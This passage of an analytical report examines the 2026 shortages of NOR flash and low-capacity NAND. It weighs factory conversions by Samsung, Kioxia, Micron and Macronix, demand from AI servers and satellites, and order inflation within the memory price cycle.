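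A DRAM plant first builds the transistors and the capacitors that hold the data, then connects them with layers of metal. The wiring steps are slow and can hold up the earlier ones. Samsung is turning Line 12 into an "end fab" that does only the wiring, for wafers from nearby Line 15, where the company makes its two newest generations of DRAM. Samsung can then finish more wafers from Line 15. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, expects general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026.

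How much of this counts as AI memory depends on what the DRAM is used for. Samsung's HBM4 stacks use the newest generation of DRAM, called 1c, and Samsung expects its HBM revenue to more than triple in 2026, according to Li and Chen (2026), in *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND*. But Chen describes the extra capacity as general-purpose, and ordinary servers use 1c DRAM too. 장 attributes the DRAM shortage to spending on AI infrastructure, which has raised demand for server DRAM as well as HBM. So AI is a large part of why Samsung wanted the building, even if much of the DRAM wired there is never installed alongside an AI processor.

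The timing fits this view less well. Samsung announced the end of its MLC NAND well before the steep price rises of 2026, and the product was already in decline. Li and Chen say that 2D NAND went mainly into cheap storage such as USB drives, and that demand fell as suppliers moved to 3D. EMSNow's *MLC NAND Spot Prices Reportedly Triple Since Late 2025*, citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, attributes MLC's exit from the market to weak profits. Samsung would probably have closed the line eventually. The AI boom gave it a very good use for the space, and therefore a reason not to keep the line running once MLC prices recovered.

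The loss may also be smaller than the line's nominal capacity suggests. At 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, the line could process about a million a year. But heise's *Further scarcity*, citing Chosun Biz, reports that Samsung planned to cut its NAND output by only about 200,000 wafers in 2026, from 4.9 million to just under 4.7 million. Line 12 may already have been running well below capacity in 2025, when the conversion began. These figures may also leave out such old chips, since heise describes the wafers as NAND for solid-state drives.

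Samsung intends to replace the lost storage capacity. TrendForce reports that its plant in Xi'an, China, which makes about 40% of Samsung's NAND, is moving from 128-layer chips to chips with more than 200 layers. Each new wafer will hold far more data than one from Line 12. But the new chips are little help to a maker of factory controllers that needs an old MLC part of a few gigabytes and has already qualified it.

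### What the other makers withdrew

Kioxia matters more than Samsung for SLC NAND, since it had 35% of sales in 2024. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would discontinue its chips in TSOP packages, thin cases that mostly hold low-capacity MLC NAND. On 31 March its Chinese arm sent customers a second notice, covering certain floating-gate products and an early kind of 3D NAND. TrendForce's *Kioxia Reportedly Exits 2D NAND Market* (2026) reports both announcements, citing TechNews, which concludes that Kioxia will have left 2D NAND entirely by 2029.

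Kioxia may not discontinue every SLC chip. Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia discontinues 2D NAND products, last shipments to be made in 2028* lists the affected 2D chips as SLC made at 32 nanometres, MLC at 24, and MLC and TLC at 15. The list does not include SLC at 24 nanometres, the process GigaDevice uses for most of its SLC NAND. A customer notice from Swissbit (2026), a Swiss maker of industrial storage, lists the same three processes and cell types but doesn't specify which cell types are made on which process. SLC NAND will lose its largest supplier if TechNews is right, but the loss will be smaller if Kioxia keeps a newer SLC process.

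Kioxia is still shipping these chips. Customers had until 30 September 2026 to place their last orders, and final shipments run until the end of 2028. The notice by itself therefore did not reduce supply in the first half of 2026, when SLC NAND prices more than doubled. It probably added to the pressure on supply later in the year, because customers had to order several years' worth of chips by September.

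The evidence for Kioxia's motive is mostly indirect. Tom's Hardware reasons that it makes little sense for the company to keep capacity for 2D NAND while AI is driving up demand for newer flash, and EMSNow reports that Kioxia is preparing 332-layer chips aimed at data-centre operators such as Amazon and Microsoft. But the reasons Kioxia gave for dropping TSOP packages were the end of a packaging material, changing demand and production constraints. Swissbit says it had to discontinue some of its own products because of Kioxia's notice and because it expects limits on Kioxia's long-term manufacturing capacity. As a customer, Swissbit is well placed to know about those limits, but its notice doesn't mention AI.

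Micron, the second-largest supplier of SLC NAND, is discontinuing selected NOR, NAND and old DRAM parts. Its customer notice of 30 January, *End of Life of Select DRAM 80s/100s, NAND 60s and NOR 60s* (2026), suggests replacements for all 29 of the NOR parts and for 16 of the 34 packaged NAND parts, often a newer version of the same chip. For the other NAND parts, it tells customers to contact a sales representative. Micron warns that the replacements may not be drop-in compatible, and for two 1 Gb NOR parts it suggests chips whose part numbers indicate a quarter of the capacity.

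The notice sets the last order date as 31 August 2026 and the last shipment date as 1 September 2027. It gives the reason as "Supply Flexibility/Security", which is too vague to identify a cause. Li and Chen write that Micron completed its move to an all-3D range between 2020 and 2022, but that move can't have included its SLC NAND, because Micron is still offering newer versions of 1, 2 and 4 Gb chips.

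Micron's preference for data-centre products is much clearer in its 3D NAND business. In *Micron exits mobile NAND after dropping its Crucial retail business*, Shilov (2026) reported on 5 December that the company is leaving the phone storage market and shifting 3D NAND output to high-margin data-centre drives. This doesn't reduce the supply of SLC NAND, but it does suggest that Micron is unlikely to put new money into a small, low-capacity product.

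SK Hynix, like Kioxia and Micron, has limited its MLC NAND production to what existing customers need, according to TrendForce. It planned to cut NAND output from 1.9 million wafers to 1.7 million in 2026, according to heise. Its biggest expansion is in 1c DRAM, where The Elec expects 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, up from the 90,000 planned in April 2025. At least one of the lines it is converting, in its M16 plant, already made DRAM. SK Hynix therefore contributes to the MLC shortage, but its DRAM expansion is only weakly linked to the shortage of NOR flash or SLC NAND.

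Infineon's sale of its NOR business to Winbond changes who owns that supply without in itself reducing it.

### How the MLC shortage spread

TrendForce predicted in January that the world's MLC NAND capacity would fall by 41.7% in 2026, mainly because of Samsung. Demand was fairly stable. Most buyers make industrial controls, cars, medical devices or network equipment, and can't easily redesign their products to avoid the chip. TrendForce also expected limited long-term growth in these markets, which helps explain why no large maker built replacement capacity.

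Some of these buyers are switching to 4 Gb and 8 Gb SLC chips, which use a lot of factory capacity for the amount of data they store. Replacing 8 Gb of MLC with 8 Gb of SLC takes twice as many cells and, on a similar process, about twice the silicon. TrendForce found in July that no major supplier planned to add capacity soon.

The size of this migration is unknown. TrendForce gives no volumes, and its July report says both that customers are considering the change and that they have begun it. SLC chips also store too little data for many MLC users. Still, this migration is the most plausible way that Samsung's closure could have caused a shortage of SLC NAND. TrendForce also reported in June that several international suppliers were gradually leaving low-capacity products, which reduces the supply of SLC NAND directly.

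Other MLC buyers turned to Macronix, which had chosen low-capacity eMMC products to avoid competing with the four large makers that dominate high-capacity NAND. DIGITIMES gives the capacities as 4 to 32 gigabits, but 理財周刊 lists 8, 16 and 32 gigabytes. The correct unit is probably gigabytes, because 8, 16 and 32 gigabytes are common eMMC capacities.

To make these products, Macronix took capacity from its older ones. TrendForce reported in January that Macronix had already cut some NOR capacity to make more MLC NAND, and expected this to reduce the world's NOR capacity. *旺宏股民心淌血！近4個月股價崩近5成 今法說能成救命稻草？* (黃, 2026) reports that Macronix also moved part of its NOR and read-only memory capacity to eMMC in the first half of 2026. Output suffered during the changeover, and the share of working eMMC chips rose more slowly than investors had expected, so the market lost some NOR before it gained the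 full benefit in eMMC. By September, according to 理財周刊, more than 70% of Macronix's NAND capacity was making MLC.

Macronix's chairman, Miin-Chyou Wu, confirmed much of this chain of events on an earnings call on 27 October. *記憶體缺貨潮延續？旺宏曝不再擴NOR、全力衝eMMC產品* (黃, 2026) reports him as saying that Samsung, Kioxia and others had moved resources to high-capacity products and left an opening in low-density NAND. He attributed a third-quarter fall in NOR shipments to Macronix's shift of existing capacity to NAND, and denied that NOR demand had weakened. New capacity will go mainly to NAND and eMMC, and Macronix has no plan to expand its total NOR capacity. *Macronix halts NOR expansion, phases out ROM* (Han, 2026) adds that the company will give up read-only memory for game consoles and spend more than NT$30 billion, mainly on eMMC and other NAND.

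Wu has an interest in telling investors that demand for all his products is strong, but Macronix's revenue figures fit his account of where the capacity went. *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR* (黃, 2026) reports that NAND, including eMMC, overtook NOR in the third quarter, with 47% of the company's revenue against 46%. In the previous quarter, NOR had led by 48% to 43%.

The shift may also have delayed 3D NOR, a denser kind of NOR flash. Blocks and Files reported in February that Macronix's NAND expansion would delay its 3D NOR chips by two years.

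Macronix cannot replace Samsung. Wu said Macronix was too small to serve all the customers looking for low-density NAND, and its planned expansion of 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month is about a twentieth of Line 12's capacity.

### What a wafer earns

Chipmakers spend roughly the same amount processing a wafer whichever of these older flash chips it carries. A maker short of capacity therefore compares the revenue each type of chip would bring in per wafer, which is the number of working chips multiplied by the price of each. Makers don't publish these figures by product, but the cell sizes given earlier allow a rough illustration.

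EMSNow reports that 64 Gb MLC NAND, one of the three chips, was selling for $20 to $28 on the spot market in spring 2026. The table shows the prices at which a wafer of either of the other two chips would bring in as much as a wafer of MLC. The assumptions are that memory cells take up 60% of each chip, that 80% of the wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimetres ends up as working chips, and that the MLC is made on a 20-nanometre process, which falls between the two that Kioxia uses.

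| Chip | Process | Silicon per bit | Working chips per wafer | Price per chip for equal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 Gb MLC NAND | 20 nm | 800 nm² | about 620 | $20–28 (actual spot price) |
| 4 Gb SLC NAND | 24 nm | 2,300 nm² | about 3,400 | $3.60–5.00 |
| 256 Mb NOR flash | 45 nm | 20,000 nm² | about 6,200 | $2.00–2.80 |

On these assumptions, an MLC wafer brings in about $12,000 to $17,000. A maker would do better to switch from NOR to MLC if its 256 Mb NOR chips sold for less than about $2, and to stay with NOR if they sold for more than about $2.80. The threshold is higher for a maker with older equipment, because a NOR chip made at 65 nanometres takes up about twice the area and would need to sell for twice the price. Small chips also use a larger share of their area for supporting circuits, which raises the threshold further.

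The change in the value of MLC wafers relative to NOR wafers is more informative than the current level. EMSNow reports that the MLC price had risen by more than 300% since the end of 2025, which would put the earlier price below $5 to $7. At that price an MLC wafer brought in at most about $4,000, and a NOR wafer could match it if 256 Mb chips sold for only 50 to 70 cents each. NOR contract prices roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, but MLC prices rose more. Even if the MLC price only tripled, as EMSNow's headline states, the value of an MLC wafer relative to a NOR wafer rose by around 40%. If the price quadrupled, that relative value nearly doubled.

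The comparison makes MLC look better than it is in some ways. Spot prices often rise faster than the contract prices most customers pay. eMMC also needs a controller chip and more complicated packaging, and a new product usually has a lower yield. If 60% of the chips on an MLC wafer worked instead of 80%, the wafer's revenue would fall by a quarter.

Macronix's actual revenue per wafer is of the same order. NOR and NAND together brought in about NT$22.5 billion in the third quarter. At 25,000 wafers a month, that is about NT$300,000 a wafer, or $9,500 at the exchange rate in StorageNewsletter's *Macronix*, a summary of the company's second-quarter results. The true average is lower, because Macronix makes some of its chips on smaller wafers at another plant. The figure also combines NOR and NAND, so it can't be used to compare their revenue per wafer. But the company's gross margin, the share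 of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 13.5% to 70.5% in a year, so NOR was hardly a loss-making product when Macronix moved capacity out of it.

The illustration covers only the choice between kinds of flash. But Samsung was choosing between flash and DRAM, and by January 2026 DRAM was much scarcer. heise reported that kits of DDR5, the DRAM in current PCs, had at least tripled in price within weeks, while solid-state drive prices had risen by 80–100%.

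### Whether a NAND plant can make DRAM

One objection to the whole account is that makers cannot switch the same equipment between NAND and DRAM. On this view, AI has caused shortages of both, but HBM has not taken NAND's capacity, and relieving one shortage would not relieve the other.

The objection is right about the equipment. A DRAM cell keeps its charge in a tall, narrow capacitor, which flash doesn't have. A 3D NAND plant needs machines that lay down hundreds of thin layers and others that etch deep holes through all of them. Some machines, such as those for cleaning and inspecting wafers, can serve both, but a manager can't switch a line between NAND and DRAM from month to month as prices change.

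Samsung reused the building but not the old equipment. 장 and Chen both report that it moved the equipment out before preparing the plant for DRAM work. A chip plant needs a large cleanroom with filtered air and a supply of power, gases and very pure water, and a new one takes years to build. IT之家's *三星电子整并通用DRAM后端制造设施* (2026), citing the Seoul Economic Daily, describes a similar plan for another part of the site, which it calls H1. Samsung has already removed old production lines there, and it can have the new facility ready sooner by using the existing cleanroom for the later steps of DRAM production.

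The refit of Line 12 still took about a year, even though Samsung made it easier by giving the plant only the metal-wiring steps of DRAM production. A complete DRAM process would have needed many more kinds of new machines.

NAND and DRAM can also compete for space within a single site. In November 2025 DIGITIMES reported that Samsung was considering cutting NAND capacity at Pyeongtaek P1 and Hwaseong, which each made both NAND and DRAM. Samsung had planned to make DRAM, NAND and chips for outside customers at another Pyeongtaek plant, P4, but TrendForce reports that the company's recent plans use the whole plant for DRAM. The NAND production displaced there had been planned but never started.

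Modern NAND also needs more factory space. Micron is spending about $24 billion on a new NAND cleanroom in Singapore, and TechInsights' *Why Micron’s Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) concludes that it will mostly prevent a fall in output. Newer chips take more steps and more time to make, so a plant of a given size finishes fewer wafers. This gives manufacturers a reason to drop old products even if DRAM is not a concern. Some of the fall in NAND wafers at Samsung and SK Hynix may therefore be a side effect of upgrading, a possibility heise also raises.

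NOR flash and 2D NAND are both flat flash chips made with many of the same steps, so Macronix was able to move existing capacity from NOR to 2D NAND over a few months. It lost output during the change but didn't have to empty a building, and it could presumably move some of that capacity back if NOR became the better business. Samsung can't do this at Line 12, because the NAND equipment is gone and the DRAM plant next door depends on the space.

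### How much NOR capacity was lost

The chips that Macronix now makes in place of NOR are mostly MLC NAND and eMMC for consumer electronics, industrial equipment and cars. They are not HBM, and few of them will be used in AI servers. A manufacturer of factory controllers that cannot get NOR chips in 2026 may be short because the capacity went to eMMC for products such as set-top boxes. Demand for AI memory still contributed to this shift, because it encouraged the larger makers to leave the MLC business to Macronix.

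The shift in capacity also looks modest. Macronix had 17% of NOR sales in 2024. If it had moved a quarter of its NOR capacity to NAND, world NOR supply would have fallen by about 4%. Winbond, which had 27% of sales, aimed to raise its NOR capacity by 30–40% in a year, according to a February report by Blocks and Files. That would add 8–11% to world supply if capacity is roughly in line with sales.

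TrendForce wrote in June that suppliers had announced no significant expansion, which seems to conflict with Winbond's plan. Winbond may have meant to get much of the increase by improving processes and yields on its existing lines, which TrendForce expects the major suppliers to do. It may also have fallen behind schedule. But if Winbond came close to its target, it more than made up for the capacity Macronix removed, and lost capacity alone can't explain why NOR flash was among the first memory products that makers had to ration.

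## The view that AI equipment is itself using up the supply

AI servers need NOR flash as well as HBM, and enough demand from them could cause a NOR shortage even if makers had kept all their factory capacity. According to TrendForce's September 2026 research, reported by 蘇, an AI server needs three to five times as much NOR as a conventional one. TrendForce names AI and space communications as the main sources of new demand in 2026. 林 (2026), in *快閃記憶體是什麼？*, goes further and calls AI servers the main cause of the NOR shortage.

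There is good evidence that AI servers contain many NOR chips and that data-centre buyers are getting chips that other customers want. The share of the world's supply that data centres take is much less certain.

### Where an AI server uses NOR

Many parts of an AI server have their own processors, which need firmware to work. The AI infrastructure engineering site manishklach lists the motherboard, management controller, network cards and retimers among the parts whose firmware is usually stored in NOR flash.

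The main processors load their startup firmware from NOR flash, much as a PC does. Servers often keep a second copy of this firmware on another chip so that a failed update can't disable a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The management controller is a small, separate computer on the motherboard that stays on when the server is off. It lets an operator remotely restart the server, update its firmware or check its temperature. It usually runs its own version of Linux, which takes up tens of megabytes, and often has a backup copy.

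GPUs, the processors that do most of the AI work, also need a small amount of firmware. They exchange results constantly, so each one often has its own fast network card. Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB300-NVL72*, a specification for a rack of Nvidia servers, also lists data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with a more capable processor.

TrendForce says that AI servers contain many retimers and that each needs its own NOR chip. Data moves between the chips in a server at tens of billions of bits per second on each wire, and at that speed the signal blurs within a few tens of centimetres. A retimer partway along reads the bits and sends out a clean copy. The NOR chip stores the retimer's microcode, a short low-level program that the retimer has to load every time it powers up.

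TrendForce also says that retimers raise demand for high-density NOR and for Octal NOR, a fast type with eight data lines. This claim is harder to accept because a retimer's microcode normally takes up well under a megabyte. Retimers probably add many NOR chips to a server but little total memory capacity.

### Counting the chips

Published counts of the NOR chips in a rack of AI servers differ by a factor of almost 20. In February 2026 Blocks and Files reported up to 30, citing the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. In August Winbond's president, Pei-Ming Chen, said a rack may contain 500 to 600, with densities from 64 Mb to 2 Gb, according to TrendForce's *Winbond Says Customers Seek LTAs Through 2030* (2026).

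The lower figure is probably for one server. TweakTown, a hardware news site, says Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 18 servers and 9 switches. At 30 chips per server, the 18 servers would contain 540 chips.

A count by component gives a similar result. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in the rack, or four GPUs and two main processors per server. Everything else in this table is an assumption, including the number and density of NOR chips for each part.

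| Part | Number per server | NOR chips | Density of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors, with backup firmware | 2 | 4 | 512 Mb | 2,048 Mb |
| Management controller, with backup | 1 | 2 | 512 Mb | 1,024 Mb |
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 64 Mb | 256 Mb |
| Network cards | 4 | 4 | 256 Mb | 1,024 Mb |
| DPU, with backup | 1 | 2 | 256 Mb | 512 Mb |
| Retimers | 4 | 4 | 64 Mb | 256 Mb |
| **Whole server** | | **20** | | **5,120 Mb** |

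The AI server has 20 chips that hold 640 megabytes in total. A conventional server might have two chips for its start-up firmware, two for its management controller and one for its network card. At the same densities, those five chips would hold 288 megabytes. The AI server therefore has four times as many chips, which is in the middle of TrendForce's range, but only 2.2 times the capacity. 林 takes TrendForce's ratio to mean capacity, which would be right only if the AI server also used denser chips than the conventional one.

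If each of the 9 switches has six chips of 256 Mb, the whole rack has 414 chips totaling about 106,000 Mb. That is somewhat below Winbond's figure, but the count leaves out power supplies, cooling equipment and other small controllers.

Wccftech cites an estimate by the bank Citi that Nvidia could ship up to 100,000 racks of its next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. If those racks resemble the one above, they would need about 41 million NOR chips with an average density of 256 Mb. If each rack instead used 600 chips of 1 Gb each, close to the top of Winbond's range, they would need 60 million chips with nearly six times the total capacity.

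Under the earlier assumptions, a 45-nanometre wafer yields about 6,200 chips of 256 Mb, so the racks' 41 million chips would require about 560 wafers a month. That is a small fraction of the roughly 25,000 wafers a month that Macronix alone can process. The high case would require around 3,200 wafers a month, which is clearly significant for a company of Macronix's size.

### Data-centre orders at Macronix and Winbond

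The best support for the view that AI equipment is using up the supply comes from Macronix. Its chairman, Wu, told investors on the October earnings call that data centres' demand for high-density NOR was crowding out supply to other uses, as 黃 reports. 鉅亨網's *【旺宏法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/27* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the same call, adds that data-centre customers are moving from 512 Mb chips to 1 and 2 Gb. A 2 Gb chip takes about as much silicon as four 512 Mb chips, so this shift uses more capacity even if the number of servers stays the same.

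Macronix told investors that it gives priority to important applications and long-standing customers, and that it can't change the allocation often because a chip takes five or six months to make. It also said that its supply to carmakers was still growing, though their share of its NOR revenue had fallen. But its total NOR shipments, measured by memory capacity, fell by about 12% in the third quarter. If supply to both carmakers and data centres rose in that quarter, shipments to its other customers fell by considerably more than 12%. Some of that drop came from Macronix's decision to move production capacity to NAND.

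The summary gives data centres' share of Macronix's NOR revenue as 47%, but it treats data centres as identical to the company's "computer" category, which may also include PCs. An investor asked how much of the category's volume went to data centres, and Macronix declined to say. Another asked whether the demand came from a few AI customers or from servers in general. The company replied only that high-density NOR goes mostly into the newest data centres.

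Even so, the computer category has grown faster than the rest. It made up 37% of Macronix's NOR revenue a year earlier, and 黃 reports total NOR revenue rose 158% over the year. Revenue from computers therefore more than tripled, while revenue from all other uses roughly doubled. PCs are unlikely to explain the difference. *華邦電出貨暴增67%、環球晶拚賺18元、PC半導體為何逢逆風？* (蘇, 2026) quotes an analyst who says buyers of PC chips are ordering cautiously and expects weak demand into early 2027.

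But Nvidia's racks can't account for most of it either. Macronix's computer category brought in about NT$5.2 billion ($165 million) in the third quarter. The Commercial Times estimated in February that one of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems contained up to $600 of NOR. Even if prices have since quadrupled, Nvidia is already shipping 25,000 racks a quarter, and Macronix supplies every NOR chip in them, those racks would bring in only $60 million a quarter, a little over a third of the category.

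Other companies' AI servers and network switches may make up part of the rest, and ordinary servers probably account for a good deal of it. Manufacturers ship more than ten million servers a year. At 2,304 Mb each, ten million conventional servers need about twice as much NOR as 100,000 Vera Rubin racks. Data-centre demand is therefore quite different from AI demand, though much of the reporting treats them as the same.

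Winbond's move into AI servers is more recent. Han (2026), in *Winbond NOR flash reportedly enters Nvidia supply chain*, cites industry sources who said the company was about to supply Nvidia for the first time and expected it to win a major share of the orders. Shipments were timed to Vera Rubin's launch in the second half of 2026. According to the headline of the Chinese version, DIGITIMES's *（獨家）華邦電NOR Flash首度打入NVIDIA供應鏈 挑戰奪5成市佔* (2026), Winbond is aiming for a 50% share. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體續旺！華邦電擴大NOR Flash版圖 Fed升息考驗估值*, reports a similar estimate from an adviser at Cathay Securities, 40–50% of the supply for AI servers.

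These are expectations about a product launch, and the stockbroker was recommending Winbond's shares. But if they are right, Winbond, the largest NOR maker, is now committing some of its high-density output to Nvidia, and its other customers will be competing with Nvidia for Winbond's chips for the first time.

### AI outside the data centre

AI can also raise NOR demand in devices that run models locally. In its September research, TrendForce added AI PCs and robots to its earlier examples of products whose firmware is growing several-fold.

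NOR suits only small models. A model with 10 million parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 10 megabytes at one byte each, which fits in a 128 Mb chip. A model with 100 million parameters needs a 1 Gb chip. Even a 2 Gb chip holds only about 500 million parameters at half a byte each, and most designers would turn to NAND long before models reached that size. An AI PC, for example, already has a solid-state drive to hold its models.

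So the extra demand comes mainly from devices with small models, such as cameras and voice-controlled appliances. TrendForce doesn't estimate how many there are, but 28 million devices moving from a 128 Mb chip to a 512 Mb one would need as many extra megabits as the 100,000 racks in the example. The world builds more than three times that many vehicles in a year, so larger software in cars could add as much demand without any AI.

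### SLC NAND

AI equipment is a much weaker explanation for the shortage of SLC NAND. TrendForce wrote in June that AI in factories, robots and high-end network switches had strengthened demand. But it described demand growth for most SLC NAND products as "relatively modest" and put more weight on falling supply.

Switches are the clearest link to AI data centres, which need many of them to connect their GPUs. Suppose each of the 100,000 racks needs 20 switches, inside and outside the rack, and each switch contains an 8 Gb SLC NAND chip that costs $10. The chips would cost $20 million in total, less than 1% of the $2.7 billion SLC NAND market of 2025.

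The server boot drives and write buffers that TrendForce mentions could use far more flash, but probably not the kind that is in short supply. Drive makers can run part of a 3D NAND chip at one bit per cell to make a fast, durable buffer. People in the industry often call this SLC too, but it uses none of the low-capacity chips that factories and router makers can't get.

Winbond is more optimistic than TrendForce about demand and expects SLC NAND to drive its growth for several years. That growth doesn't require AI to be the main customer, since Winbond would also gain from buyers whose other suppliers have left the market.

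### Satellites

TrendForce identifies low-orbit satellites and their ground antennas as the other main source of new NOR demand, one unrelated to AI. The satellites use NOR to start quickly and to store backup firmware, because nobody can replace a corrupted chip in orbit. The antennas use it so that operators can update their software remotely. TrendForce says Taiwanese and American makers have an advantage in NOR for space because the chips must withstand radiation and extreme temperatures.

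The ground antennas probably matter more for the shortage than the satellites. Ten thousand satellites with 50 NOR chips each would need 500,000 chips, about as many as 900 AI racks by Winbond's count. Ten million new antennas with one 256 Mb chip each would need 10 million chips, a quarter of the total for the 100,000 racks in the example. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that satellite internet could be a significant source of demand for NOR.

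Satellite customers also compete for Macronix's NAND. The company says that communications is the largest use of its eMMC and that demand from low-orbit satellites keeps growing. Some of the capacity it took from NOR is therefore serving these customers.

### How large AI's share could be

No published estimate gives AI's share of world NOR demand. The available figures only allow rough estimates, which depend heavily on their assumptions.

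| Starting point | Further assumptions | AI's share of world NOR |
|---|---|---|
| 414 chips per rack, average 256 Mb | 100,000 racks; world output of 75,000 wafers a month | under 1% |
| 600 chips per rack, 1 Gb each | the same | about 4% |
| $600 of NOR per rack | 100,000 racks; the 2025 market of $3.1 billion | about 2% |
| AI servers need 3–5 times as much NOR | AI servers are 15% of all servers; servers used 10–20% of NOR before AI | about 4–13% |

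The figure for world output assumes that half of Macronix's 12-inch wafers carry NOR and that Macronix makes about a sixth of the world's supply. The first three rows cover only Nvidia's racks, at a shipment rate that Citi does not expect before 2027. The last row covers every AI server, so it should be higher.

The $600 in the Commercial Times estimate is unlikely to refer to one server with 30 chips, because the chips would then cost $20 each on average, far too much for a mix that starts at 64 Mb. Under that reading, a rack would contain $10,800 of NOR, and 100,000 racks would use more than $1 billion of it, a third of the 2025 market.

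AI servers therefore probably use between 1% and 13% of the world's NOR, and most of the growth in volume could still come from elsewhere. Their demand could still raise prices considerably, because most buyers can't build their products without the chip and so cut their orders very little when its price rises. If doubling the price reduced orders by only 5%, a 5% increase in demand would double the price while supply stayed fixed.

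AI buyers are also less sensitive to price than almost anyone else. *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* (Mujtaba) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million. The Commercial Times expected the NOR in a rack to reach $900 within a couple of years, about 0.01% of the rack's cost. A buyer with so little at stake in the NOR price will pay several times the usual amount rather than delay a rack.

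The effect should be strongest in high-density chips, where AI's share is larger than in the market as a whole. AI servers have little use for the 1 to 16 Mb chips found in small appliances, but a manufacturer short of capacity may make fewer of them in order to produce denser chips.

The timing fits this view less well. Winbond was already raising its NOR prices in autumn 2025, when its president attributed the demand to cars, PCs and networking, according to 魏 (2025) in 鉅亨網. He also said that customers' move to chips of twice the density had halved the number of chips Winbond could get from a wafer, but he did not link this move to AI servers. By February 2026, Macronix was citing strong demand from AI servers, so AI may have contributed to the price rises in the first half of the year. Nvidia didn't plan to ship the first Vera Rubin racks until the third quarter, so they could have contributed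 to those rises only if customers ordered the chips for them well in advance.

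## The view that this is a memory price cycle that will turn

Memory prices have soared and collapsed many times, and some analysts expect the 2026 rise to end the same way. On this view, a modest shortage of NOR flash and SLC NAND frightened customers into buying more than they needed, which made the shortage worse, and prices will fall once the extra buying stops.

Jim Handy, founder of the US research firm Objective Analysis, predicts that memory prices in general will collapse. In *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, Lee (2026) quotes him calling the surge "temporary". Handy says makers based their current output on demand forecasts from two years ago, which proved too low. He doubts that demand for AI is growing fast enough to justify the spending of companies such as Google and Meta, which he puts at roughly 40% of their revenue. He expects prices to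 return eventually to 2024 levels when these companies cut back. If earlier cycles are a guide, memory makers' gross margins could drop from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters.

Handy's argument depends on AI spending, which matters less for these two chips than for memory as a whole. AI servers use a small share of the world's NOR and probably an even smaller share of its SLC NAND. A better argument that prices for these chips will fall starts with how customers respond when a supplier rations chips.

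### How rationing inflates orders

Suppose ten factories each need 100 chips a month, but their supplier can make only 500 and fills half of each order. Next month each factory orders 200, hoping to receive 100. The supplier still makes 500, so each factory still gets 50. Unfilled orders have grown from 500 to 1,500, although the factories need no more chips than before. When output recovers to 1,000, each factory gets its 100 chips and cancels the rest of its order, so the supplier's orders halve even though the factories' needs haven't changed.

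This is double ordering, and a much smaller shortage can start it. Suppose instead that the supplier can make 900 of the 1,000 chips. Each month, every factory works out what share of its last order arrived and raises its next order to compensate. Total orders then grow by a ninth every month.

| Month | Chips needed | Chips ordered | Chips delivered | Share of orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
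| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 900 | 81% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,372 | 900 | 66% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,694 | 900 | 53% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 2,091 | 900 | 43% |
| After supply recovers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

By the eighth month, a 10% shortage looks like one of more than 50%. Real buyers are less mechanical, and suppliers try to spot inflated orders. But a buyer can also place the same order with several distributors, keep the first delivery and cancel the rest, which is harder for a chipmaker to detect.

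Surplus orders of this kind don't use up any chips, but they strengthen the maker's position in price negotiations and may persuade it to build too much capacity. Stockpiling does take chips off the market. A factory that wants to raise its stock from one month's supply to three within a quarter has to buy five months' worth in that quarter, 67% more than it uses. If customers with a fifth of total demand did this, total demand would rise by 13%. If they ran down the extra stock over the following six months, they would buy a third less than they used.

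NOR flash and SLC NAND chips are easy to hoard because they are small, cheap and keep for years. Rising prices also give buyers a good reason to hoard them. In June, TrendForce forecast that SLC NAND prices could rise by another 70–75% in the second half of the year, an increase that would far exceed the cost of storing the chips. Running out would be even worse than paying the higher price, since one missing chip can hold up a car or a factory controller. Hoarding is therefore sensible for each customer, even though it makes the overall shortage worse.

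### Earlier shortages and gluts

The NOR shortage of 2017 resembled the present one. Evertiq's *Prices of NOR Flash products go up 20% sequentially for 3Q* (2017) reports that DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research arm, attributed it to new demand from OLED phone screens and touch-display chips. As now, suppliers were also leaving the NOR market. The US chipmaker Cypress was making less NOR as it turned to other chips for cars and industry, and another memory maker had put its NOR factory up for sale.

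Other makers responded by expanding. Winbond planned to add 6,000 wafers a month for NOR by the end of 2017, about 7% of the world capacity of 88,000. DRAMeXchange expected most of the industry's new capacity to arrive only in the second half of 2018, because makers needed time to install equipment and run trials. In October 2017, TrendForce's *NOR Flash Supply to Remain Tight in 2018* (2017) predicted another year of scarcity, but NOR prices were falling by the end of 2018.

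The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 affected far more of the industry. Carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and makers of laptops and other electronics took the factory capacity this freed. When car sales recovered, carmakers couldn't get it back. Buyers in many industries then ordered more chips than they needed. PC and phone sales weakened in 2022, and customers used up their stocks instead of buying more. The analyst Claus Aasholm recalls in Evertiq's *Semiconductor supply chain on the edge?* (2026) that large memory makers ended up running their factories at full capacity while selling at negative gross margins.

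The slump also reached NOR and SLC NAND, and sales of both fell in 2023. Industrial customers were slow to use up the chips they had bought, and Macronix was still losing money in 2025.

That glut probably helped cause the shortage. Makers had little reason to invest in chips that lost them money, and customers with full warehouses had little reason to keep buying. When demand recovered, customers needed chips to use and to restock, but makers had added little capacity. A return to 2024 prices, as Handy predicts for memory generally, would mean another glut of these chips. Prices could stay that low for a year or two, but some makers would again lose money and cut output.

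### Stockpiling in 2026

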